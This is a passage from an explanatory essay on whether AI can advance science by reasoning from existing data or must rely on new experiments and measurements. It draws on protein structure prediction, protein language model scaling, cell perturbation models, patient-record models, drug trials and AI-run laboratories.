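Real observations are also much less informative than the ones in the arithmetic. The table shows how many are needed on average to gain 20 bits of information, assuming they are independent.

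| Kind of yes-or-no observation | Information from each | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers equally likely, always accurate | 1 bit | 20 |
| "Yes" only 1% of the time, always accurate | 0.081 bits | about 250 |
| Both answers equally likely, wrong 40% of the time | 0.029 bits | about 690 |

Medical observations often resemble the last two rows, because most side effects are rare and most patients differ in ways that nobody has recorded.

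The limit on errors is also useful only if K is small. The laws of physics may have a short description, but living things also result from billions of years of accidents, so even perfect knowledge of those laws wouldn't be enough to deduce that horses exist. A human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits before compression.

### Thinking in place of experiments

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more practical case in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In answering *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they first concede that faster thinking doesn't speed up everything. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip to 72 minutes, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

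But they think intelligence can also reduce how much experimenting is needed. A clever enough reasoner may notice that old observations already answer the question, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can also run several tests at once and separate their effects afterwards. People already do some of this when experiments are expensive. Engineers release unfinished software and fix it later, but they spend years getting a space probe right and fit as many instruments into it as they can.

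Their main example is Einstein's theory of general relativity, which they say waited eight years for a test on new data, until astronomers measured how the sun bent starlight during the 1919 eclipse. They think the wait didn't delay progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Scientists prefer new observations because people are good at fitting theories to old ones, and a more honest reasoner wouldn't need that safeguard.

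They don't mention that Einstein corrected his own prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight by working on the theory, without any measurement of starlight, which supports their argument. He finished the theory only in November 1915, so the eight years must run from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction that was about half the correct value. A German expedition set out to test that prediction in 1914, but the war stopped it.

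Mercury is a less convincing example. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported the oddity in its orbit in 1859 and suspected an unseen planet close to the sun. His guess was sensible because he had correctly predicted Neptune from similar irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers looked for the new planet for decades and never found it. The record of Mercury's orbit contained a vital clue to general relativity for 56 years before the theory appeared, but in 1859 it supported the idea of an unseen planet at least as well.

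Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest skipping a test by building something that works whatever the answer is. Their example is satellite navigation. When engineers launched a test satellite in 1977, some doubted that its clock would need correcting for relativity, so they built in a correction that they could switch on later. This approach works well if there are few possible answers and one device can handle them all, but not if the answers require incompatible actions, such as giving a patient a drug or withholding it.

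### Many theories fit a falling apple

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) set out to refute the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, but agrees that the first few frames would rule out an enormous number of possible worlds. After that, the returns fall quickly. Once a reasoner knows the apple falls with constant acceleration, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

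The frames also don't show that masses attract each other, which is the fact that matters most. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton. In a vacuum, each would move little more than a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between laboratory objects in 1798, but he needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

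Several other theories fit the webcam footage as well as Newton's does. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's theory, the reasoner would have to believe in an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. titotal also reveals that the post's two pictures, of an apple and some grass, came from computer graphics programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

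A commenter replies that Newton's law and Einstein's theory predict the same thing for everyday objects, so the footage can't be evidence against Einstein's theory. Solomonoff's reasoner would favour Newton's theory only if it were simpler. The reasoner measures simplicity by length, not by difficulty of computation, and Einstein's equations are short, though very hard to compute with. titotal finds it hard to believe that Einstein's theory is simpler than Newton's.

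Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly because they set different standards. Yudkowsky claims only that the reasoner would have general relativity on its list of serious candidates, while titotal asks whether it could know enough to achieve anything. The second standard matters more for research, since an engineer couldn't tell what to build from a list that contains the right theory along with thousands of wrong ones. But titotal accepts that no real AI would be limited to a few pictures. A system trained on the human record would have Cavendish's measurements and centuries of astronomy, so it could deduce far more than the example suggests.

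### What observation can't settle

Even a complete record of what happened may not show what would happen if someone acted differently. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, divides causal questions into three levels. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, summarises these as seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns which things occur together, doing concerns what happens if someone changes one of them, and imagining concerns what would have happened if the past had been different.

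Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that answers at one level almost never determine the answers at the next. "Almost never" means that if the probabilities in a causal model were picked at random, the chance of picking an exception would be zero.

Two variables are enough to show the problem. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 older people whether they walk daily and records whether they are healthy.

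| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Walks daily | 400 | 100 |
| Doesn't walk daily | 100 | 400 |

One explanation is that walking keeps people healthy. In that case, half the people happen to like walking, and 80% of the walkers stay healthy, compared with 20% of the others. Another is that good health lets people walk. In that case, half the people are healthy for reasons unrelated to walking, and 80% of the healthy go for walks, compared with 20% of the ill.

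Both explanations predict exactly this table, but if everyone walked, 800 people would be healthy under the first, while the number would stay at 500 under the second. A survey of a billion people would give the same percentages, so it couldn't show which explanation is right. Solomonoff's reasoner couldn't determine this either, because the two explanations are mirror images and about equally simple. It could still predict the next survey response very well under either of them.

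Without any assumptions, the survey gives only a wide range for how many people would be healthy if everyone walked. The 500 people who already walk would be unaffected, and 400 of them are healthy. The other 500 might all be healthy or all be ill, so the total could be from 400 to 900. By the same reasoning, between 100 and 600 would be healthy if nobody walked. These ranges overlap, so the data don't rule out that walking is harmful. An experiment would settle this quickly. If 100 people chosen by coin toss start walking and another 100 don't, about 80 walkers and 20 non-walkers would be healthy under the first explanation, and about 50 in each group under the second.

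The theorem is less discouraging than it may sound, because scientists usually know things that aren't in the table. They may know which event came first, or that people changed their behaviour for an arbitrary reason, such as a change in the law. Researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer without assigning anyone to smoke.

The human record also contains the results of a vast number of experiments. A published drug trial, for example, is static data about an intervention, which contradicts Duraisamy's claim that nobody can learn about interventions from static data. The record can't show the effects of actions that nobody has tried, unless those effects follow from something already known.

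### Joining separate literatures

Some discoveries can be made just by connecting two published facts. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the best-known example in 1986. One group of papers showed that fish oil makes blood less viscous, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to constrict. Another showed that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and painful in the cold, tend to have viscous blood, platelets that clump easily and vessels that constrict too much. The two groups of papers barely cited each other, and Swanson found nobody who had suggested fish oil as a treatment. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge".

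A small trial published in 1989 partly supported Swanson's hypothesis that fish oil could help people with Raynaud's. Some of the 32 patients took fish oil and the others took olive oil. Among patients whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease, fish oil raised the typical time before an attack in the cold from about 31 minutes to 47. It didn't help the other patients. Swanson had found a good hypothesis by reading, but he couldn't have learned from his reading which patients would benefit.

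Computers are well suited to finding connections like these because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of topics. Ten thousand topics form about 50 million pairs. Most pairs yield nothing useful, so the hard part is ranking them.

In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues tested such a ranking with a simple language model. They trained it only on abstracts of materials science papers published before a given year, then had it rank materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity. Its top 50 suggestions were on average eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in thermoelectrics research within five years, so the older papers did contain clues to later work. But the test measured which materials scientists chose to study, not which ones worked. The test in Beker's study of reaction conditions has the same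 weakness.

### AI hypotheses that researchers tested

Since 2025, researchers have tested hypotheses from much more capable systems. In February that year, Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of language model agents that propose and criticise ideas. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, a question his team had worked on for ten years. According to Sözcü's *Yapay zekadan hızlı çözüm! Bilim insanlarının yıllarını alan sonuca iki günde ulaştı*, which relays a BBC interview, the system took two days to reach the team's unpublished explanation, that pieces of DNA spread between species by using tails from different viruses. It also suggested an idea the team hadn't considered.

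The answer was easier to find than it first seemed. New Scientist later reported that the system had access to a 2023 paper by the same team that described this DNA taking tails from viruses. Penadés said that everything needed had been published, but in separate pieces, which makes the result very similar to Swanson's.

Tests in cells have supported other hypotheses. The co-scientist proposed three kinds of drug target for liver scarring, and drugs against two of them reduced signs of scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. Robin, a system from FutureHouse, suggested the eye drug ripasudil for a common cause of blindness after people had run its first round of experiments. In October 2025, researchers from Google and Yale used a model trained largely on measurements of single cells to pick out a cancer drug, silmitasertib. The model predicted that the drug would make tumour cells more visible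 to the immune system, but only when a little interferon, an immune signal, was present. Tests in cells confirmed the prediction. None of these results shows that a treatment works in patients.

For protein design, failure rates are also available. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a project in which two Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 different targets. Each design is in effect a hypothesis that a laboratory can check quickly. Over 20% of the designs worked, but the rate ranged from zero for one target to 90% for another. The results don't show how many more designs would be needed for the target with no successes.

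How an idea looks on paper is a poor guide to how it will do. In a project called SciMuse, over 100 research group leaders helped rate how interesting they found AI-generated ideas. Krenn and Champion say in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026) that even with more than 4,000 rated ideas, they can't explain what makes one interesting. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea about language models, written by either an AI or a human expert. Reviewers had earlier rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts'. Once the work was done, ratings of the AI's ideas fell much further, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures.

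### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The search began with a broad instruction to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage et al.) describes how agents surveyed a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. They found over 200,000 of these enzymes, then narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates and finally to 20. An agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences, each about 200 letters long, next to the gene for one enzyme. Bacteria have a similar arrangement in CRISPR, the defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's team named the new system ART.

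Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that the search took 949 agent sessions, 21.5 hours and 215.6 million tokens. That is about one token for every nine groups of proteins, so ordinary search programs must have done most of the sifting. The language model contributed at the end, when it read a stretch of DNA and found something nobody had told it to look for.

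The genome of one of these viruses, found on American pig farms, had been public for five years, since September 2021. The researchers who published it identified the enzyme but didn't describe the repeats or the neighbouring gene that seems to belong to the system. Anthropic's team then used another public dataset, from a 2022 experiment, on the RNA produced during an infection. They found that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules, which the scientists who ran that experiment had not been looking for.

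Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had already made essentially the same finding. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which relays the New York Times, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, using the same infection data. None of this was published, but he had used Claude constantly for three years and uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

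Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and told CNN that he can't show that it did. According to CNN's reporting, carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says information about his work may have reached the model through training, or Anthropic's scientists may have guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. He finds the second explanation more plausible. Anthropic told the New York Times that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

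Some of Anthropic's evidence suggests that Claude didn't need to know about Mestre's work to notice the repeats. The researchers asked seven Claude models to describe the system from its DNA. The four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the sequence was in the prompt. But when the models had to open files and use analysis tools, one of them succeeded only 32% of the time, often because it never read a long enough stretch to see more than one repeat. A model recalling the answer from training would presumably have done better.

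However, this experiment started after someone had chosen the right piece of DNA, so it doesn't show what led the agents to that piece among thousands of candidates, the step where leaked information or human guidance would have helped most. A fairer test would repeat the whole search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre's first uploads, and with instructions written by people who had never heard of ART.

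Both sides of the dispute over credit say that the repeats and the RNA molecules could be found in data that was already public. That same week, a team with members from Stanford reported using a model trained only on DNA to find similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes. Old biological databases therefore probably contain many more patterns that nobody has noticed.

ART's function is still unknown. Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw small RNA molecules again. But Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) notes that they haven't shown that the enzyme is active, or that it uses those molecules to make DNA. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge". For ART, that work will be done in the laboratory.

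## Do biology and medicine require new measurements?

The best-known success of AI in biology replaced a slow measurement with a calculation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single structure in the laboratory takes months to years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented a DeepMind system that usually predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence in minutes or hours. But AlphaFold could learn this only because biologists had already measured a great many structures.

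### What AlphaFold learned from

The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 100,000 unique proteins by the time of AlphaFold. Determining one structure costs around $100,000 by a common estimate, so repeating the work would cost about $10 billion.

AlphaFold also looks up related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so comparing many related sequences shows which parts of the chain lie close together. Reading a sequence is far cheaper than determining a structure, and the largest sequence collection the team used covered 2.2 billion proteins.

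DeepMind then had a first version of AlphaFold predict structures for about 356,000 more sequences, and kept the predictions with the highest confidence. A new model trained from scratch took 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the archive, and was considerably more accurate. The team made it harder for the new model to copy the first model's predictions by showing it only parts of proteins and fewer related sequences. Synthetic data helped, but the sequences were real observations, and the first model had learned from measured structures.

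In a 2020 blind test on unpublished structures, AlphaFold's typical error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms.

Accuracy still depends on what the data covers. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, while going beyond about 100 adds little. When they removed either of two large sequence collections that include proteins from environmental samples, the average score fell by less than a point out of 100, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Most proteins were already well covered and their scores barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

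AlphaFold was also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with different proteins. Its 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, can predict how small molecules such as drugs attach to proteins. According to *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, it was trained on a copy of the same archive downloaded in January 2023. In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested it and similar systems on 2,600 newer structures of proteins with small molecules attached. Their accuracy fell sharply as the structures became less similar to the training data.

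Other fields may struggle to repeat AlphaFold's success. Epoch AI quotes a US National Academies report saying that well-curated training data is scarce in the life sciences, with the notable exception of genetic sequences and structures.

### Why larger protein models stopped improving

A protein language model treats a sequence as text, with each amino acid as a token. Researchers often use these models to predict whether a mutation is harmful, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the mutant and original amino acids:

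score = log p(mutant) − log p(original)

If the original has a probability of 60% and the mutant 6%, the score is −2.3. Evolution tends to remove proteins that don't work, so a mutation that would look out of place in nature is more likely to be harmful. Researchers test the scores against experiments that each measure thousands of mutants of one protein. The ProteinGym benchmark collects 217 such experiments, according to *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026).

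Larger protein language models keep getting better at predicting natural sequences. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that their loss closely follows a power law, and concludes that further scaling can substantially improve them. But *ProGen2* (2022) found that predictions of mutation effects were best at 764 million parameters and got worse in larger models. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (2026) describes the same pattern in three other model families.

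| Model family | Better at predicting mutation effects | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million and 3 billion parameters | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

They explain the decline using PTEN, a protein that helps prevent cancer. In laboratory experiments, about 20% of its mutations were harmful. The smallest ESM2 model, with 8 million parameters, gave all amino acids similar probabilities, so it scored nearly every mutation as harmless. The largest model scored nearly all of them as very harmful because it gave the original amino acid a probability close to one at almost every position. Both models' scores had a correlation below 0.3 with the measurements, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A model with 150 million parameters reached 0.55 for the effect on cell growth.

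Across 154 experiments, ESM2 models did best on proteins where they gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 30%. At that level, all sizes did about equally well. The largest models are better at their training task but worse at the one people care about, like the Go network that predicted human moves well but played worse. A sequence can also be common because many species inherited it from the same ancestor, rather than because every alternative is harmful.

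Collecting more protein sequences has helped only unevenly. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) compared 14 models that were identical except that each was trained on the sequences known in a different year, from 2011 to 2024. The model trained on 2021 data performed worse than the one trained on 2018 data, even though the database had grown by about a billion sequences. Adding laboratory measurements made a much larger difference than adding sequences.

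| Information used | Average correlation with experiments |
|---|---|
| Sequences only, best year | 0.38 |
| Sequences and measurements of 10% of mutants | 0.52 |
| Sequences and measurements of 80% of mutants | about 0.675 |

The last two figures somewhat overstate the model's performance, because it could train on one mutation at a position and be tested on another at the same position. When the team held out whole stretches of each protein for testing, more measurements still helped, but newer sequence collections made no consistent difference.

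For beta-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to penicillin, the gains from new sequences were clearer. The correlation rose from about 0.25 with the early collections to over 0.6 with later ones. But training on a single laboratory experiment gave about 0.6 with any of the collections, so adding one experiment to an early collection raised the correlation about as much as a decade of worldwide sequencing did. Training on two or three experiments beat every model that used sequences alone. However, the experiments used for training and testing covered nearly the same mutations, so these results partly reflect a laboratory's ability to repeat its own measurements.

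The plateau may not be permanent. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* found diminishing returns and overfitting with the usual database, and reduced both by adding more varied sequences from environmental samples. *Reverse Distillation* (Catrina et al., 2026) separates what a large model shares with smaller ones from what it adds, and after this step the 15-billion-parameter ESM2 model performed best. *protein lms* (2026), a blog review of the field, notes that ProGen3 models usually improve with size once they have also trained on laboratory results. Its author still thinks a large, carefully chosen set of measured protein properties would probably help more than larger models.

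Some of the gains have come from better design. The model in *No Generation without Representation* (2026) used 62 times less training compute than the 650-million-parameter ESM2 model and came within 0.01 of its correlation. But this doesn't show that a better design could replace the measurements.

### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists can raise or lower a gene's activity in a living cell and record how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. A model that predicted these changes would let them search for drug targets without doing every experiment. Developers have trained large models on data from tens of millions of cells, partly for this purpose.

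In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five of these models and two other deep learning systems. For one test, they used data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other half.

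The simplest competitor just added the two separate effects:

predicted activity = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity

If gene A raises another gene's activity from 5 to 7, and gene B raises it from 5 to 6, a formula that adds the two increases predicts 8 for both together. Activity is on a logarithmic scale, so adding the increases means multiplying the two effects. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this formula, although the models had trained on 62 gene pairs and the formula had used none.

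Adding the effects of individual genes can't predict surprises, such as two genes that have little effect alone but a large one together. Of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, 5,035 gave surprising results. The deep learning models were no better at finding these than a rule that always predicted no change.

The team also tested the models on genes whose alteration was not covered in the training data. None of the deep models consistently predicted the effects better than the average response to altering other genes, or better than a simple linear model. Pre-training on large atlases of undisturbed cells helped little. Only a linear model pre-trained on data from altering genes in another type of cell consistently outperformed the other methods. The kind of data therefore mattered more than the amount, which makes sense because observations alone often can't show what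 an intervention will do.

The study used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines. Earlier results may have looked better because of the methods chosen for comparison. In 2023, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that GEARS, one of the systems in the later test, beat another deep learning model, a network-based method and a rule that predicted no change. *Systema* later found that simple averages did about as well as GEARS and two other established methods on ten datasets. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) used a simple method that beat the best deep learning methods.

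Much larger collections of experiments have appeared since. Tahoe-100M, released in February 2025, contains measurements of about 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines exposed to about 1,100 drug treatments, or about 55,000 combinations of treatment and cell line. Averaging 1,800 cells per combination makes each result more precise, but a model still has only 55,000 different combinations to learn from, and no data on other drugs.

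The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used Tahoe-100M and other collections to train a model called State on over 100 million altered cells. The institute reported that State distinguished the effects of different treatments better than earlier models did. State's main task was to predict how a known treatment affects a new type of cell. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* also reports better results than existing methods, but its model can't make predictions about a gene or drug missing from its training data.

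Larger datasets have therefore made models better at some predictions, but there is no convincing evidence yet that the models can predict the effects of altering unfamiliar genes. Even for new cell types, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a calibration method without a neural network matched or beat several deep models on four datasets. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that deep models do better on some newer measures and says that "the jury is still out".

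### Scaling with patient records

Models of patient histories improve steadily with more data. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), Shane Waxler and colleagues used records collected by Epic, whose software many American hospitals use. They turned each patient's diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and visits into a sequence of tokens and trained models to predict the next token. The training data covered 118 million patients and 151 billion tokens.

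The model can simulate many possible futures for a patient. If 12 of 100 simulations include a heart attack within five years, the estimated risk is 12%. As in language models, the loss fell as a power law in parameters, tokens and compute. On 78 tasks, such as predicting diagnoses or the length of a hospital stay, the largest models generally matched or beat models built for each task.

This dataset is less than half a percent of the size of DeepSeek's and averages about 1,300 tokens per patient. Epic's full collection has about 300 million patient records, so a collection ten times the size would need records for 3 billion people. Developers might gain more by adding scans, genetic data or longer histories for the same patients.

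A smaller model can also work well on long, consistent records. In 2025, Artem Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M, which has about 2 million parameters, on the medical histories of 400,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank. They then tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without retraining it. It estimates the risk of more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing models designed for single diseases.

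Delphi-2M's predictions became less accurate further ahead. Given one person who developed a disease and one who didn't, it typically gave the higher risk to the right person 76% of the time in the short term and 70% ten years ahead. It also learned some quirks of how the Biobank collected its records.

These forecasts describe what usually happens to patients under current care. They can help a hospital find people at high risk, but a different treatment may change the outcome in ways the records don't show.

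### Do general models still need clinical notes?

Clinical notes contain information that billing codes leave out, such as whether an elderly patient has anyone to help at home. A general language model can read these notes without having trained on millions of them, so the question is how much that training adds.

Specialised training may add little to a general model's ability to answer medical questions. In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared medical language models with the general models they were built from. When each model was given three worked examples, the medical version did significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest. The result shows that specialised training can make a general model worse, although most of these medical models were trained on medical papers and exam questions rather than hospital notes.

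In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025), Lavender Jiang and colleagues at NYU Langone Health trained models on 80 billion tokens of the hospital system's notes and 627 billion tokens of web text. They tested the models on five prediction tasks, including whether a patient would die or return within 30 days and whether an insurer would refuse to pay.

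Without further training, general and specialised models did poorly on every task except predicting deaths. After training on past cases with known outcomes, the researchers' 1-billion-parameter model beat general models up to 70 times its size that had received the same training, and general models up to 671 times its size that had not.

Clinical text therefore still helped in 2025, though much of the benefit came from linking notes to what happened afterwards. Newer general models may have narrowed the gap, but someone still has to give them information such as how often a particular hospital readmits its patients or which claims a local insurer rejects.

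### What no archive contains

Existing data can't include patients' responses to a drug that nobody has taken. Models can sometimes predict these responses from similar drugs or from knowledge of the disease, but the predictions can fail badly.

People with high levels of HDL, or "good" cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by about 72%, but it also raised blood pressure. In a trial with 15,000 patients, 93 people taking the drug died, compared with 59 in the control group, and Pfizer stopped the trial in 2006. Anacetrapib, which blocks the same protein, later reduced major coronary events by about 9% in a trial with 30,000 patients. The existing records didn't show that these two similar drugs would have such different effects.

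Long-term outcomes are missing from current data because they have not happened yet. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, most of whom were in their late teens or early twenties. A perfect record of every pregnancy and birth in 1950 would not have contained any of these cancers.

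A system that understood biology well enough might have suspected either danger. But to be confident that a drug is safe, it would also need to know that its understanding left out nothing important.

### What intelligence can and cannot speed up

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more progress a little extra intelligence would bring. Economists ask similar questions about land and labour. Extra intelligence helps only if nothing else is holding a task back, just as hiring another pilot doesn't help an airline that has no planes.

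Amodei lists five things that could limit what advanced AI achieves: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Missing data already limits particle physics, where clever theorists can't choose between theories because accelerators produce too little evidence.

He still expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He argues that people underestimate AI if they imagine it only analysing existing data, because it could also design experiments, direct robots or people, and invent new measurement methods. He expects intelligence to overcome many of the obstacles over time.

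Epoch AI cites a median of 28 years from the start of research on a new type of drug target to the first human trials, and about eight years for trials and approval. If AI made the early research ten times faster, the total would fall from 36 years to about 11. Even if the early research took no time, trials and approval would still take about eight years.

Amodei's answer is that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. A common rule for the number of patients a trial needs in each group is

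n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's benefit divided by the natural variation between patients. If d is 0.2, each group needs about 400 people. Doubling the benefit cuts this to 100, and doubling it again cuts it to 25. A much better drug could therefore go through a much smaller trial and, if enrolling patients was the slow part, a faster one.

However, a small trial can't rule out rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take the drug for a 95% chance that it appears at least once. And if the harm takes ten years to appear, enrolling more people won't reveal it any sooner.

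Choosing better drugs before trials begin could save even more. According to Epoch AI, drugs fail about half the time in each of the three phases of human trials. On average, each approved drug therefore requires eight trials in the first phase, four in the second and two in the third, or 14 in total. If AI could pick drugs that passed each phase 75% of the time, each approval would require about 5.5 trials. Each successful drug might still take eight years, but the same trial capacity would produce about two and a half times as many approved drugs.

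In 2016, Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that a modest improvement in how well laboratory tests predict results in patients can be worth more than testing ten times as many compounds. Suppose a company uses a mouse test to choose among drugs for depression. If the test is a poor predictor of how people respond, screening more drugs will mostly find ones that work in mice. Researchers would still need patient data to check a better test.

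Good reasoning can also get more out of each experiment. In a 1980s trial of heart attack treatments, some of the 17,187 patients received aspirin, some a drug that dissolves blood clots, some both and some neither. Every patient helped test both drugs, and the trial also showed that the drugs worked well together.

The malaria researcher Matthew Higgins spent years trying to work out the detailed structure of one protein. When his team combined its own partial model with AlphaFold's prediction, he recalled, they "could suddenly see how the whole system worked". The team still needed its laboratory work, but the prediction made that work much more useful.

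### Laboratories run by AI

If new measurements are necessary, AI can at least choose them well and have robots carry them out, as in Angello's work on reaction conditions. In 2025, Huimin Zhao's group at the University of Illinois reported using such a system to improve two enzymes. A protein language model helped choose the first mutants, robots made and tested them, and another model used the results to choose the next ones.

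After four rounds in four weeks, one enzyme's activity on a particular reaction had increased 16-fold. The other, which can help animals digest their feed, was 26 times as active in neutral conditions. The group tested fewer than 500 versions of each. Testing every version would have been impractical, since an enzyme with 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single mutations and about 16 million possible pairs. Existing sequences provided a good starting point, and a small number of new measurements was enough to achieve these gains.

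In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger experiment with a general language model. GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them. Over six rounds, the companies tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of production by 40% compared with the previous best. However, they tested only one protein, and people still helped with the protocols and materials.

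Similar systems work in materials science. In 2025, MIT researchers described one called CRESt, which tried more than 900 chemical mixtures and ran 3,500 tests in three months. It found a fuel cell catalyst that delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium.

Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, is building AI-run laboratories, mainly for physics and chemistry. It raised $300 million in 2025. The company says the best models have already exhausted the text on the internet, and compares further training on it to rereading a textbook. It says its own experiments will provide large amounts of data that exist nowhere else, including failures that journals seldom publish. Periodic has an obvious interest in saying this, and its claim that the text is exhausted doesn't fit Epoch's estimate of the public stock. But its point about failures is sound,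 because models trained on published reactions learned only what chemists usually try.

All three of these experiments had cheap tests that gave clear results quickly, which is rare in medicine. In a 2025 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine developed with AI, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so the results are promising but far from conclusive.

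Recursion, which uses robots and AI to test drugs on cells, developed REC-994 for a disease that causes abnormal clusters of blood vessels in the brain. Software that analysed images of cells had suggested the drug might work, and scans from a 62-patient trial looked encouraging after a year. Recursion abandoned the drug in May 2025 because longer follow-up had not confirmed the improvement.

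## What do forecasts of AI progress assume about data?

Many forecasters expect AI systems to automate AI research before they automate medicine, because most AI experiments run on computers, while a drug trial takes years. Some predict a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Such forecasts need assumptions about where the training data would come from, both for AI research and for the other jobs the systems would learn afterwards.

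### Buying data for every job

willdepue thinks that pre-training and reinforcement learning, with more computing power and only minor improvements, are enough to automate most knowledge work. What's missing is data coverage, so he expects automation to go only as fast as people can collect data about each job. He believes today's models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for them.

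He also expects rare data to become more valuable as models improve. A program that handles 99% of an accountant's work still needs an accountant. A dataset that covers the last 1% could be worth far more than one that took the program from 60% to 61%.

He estimates that developers pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data and will pay over $100 billion a year by 2030. For that to happen, spending would have to rise about 14-fold, nearly doubling every year for four years. Elsewhere in the essay, he predicts a rise of more than tenfold, which could mean as little as $70 billion a year.

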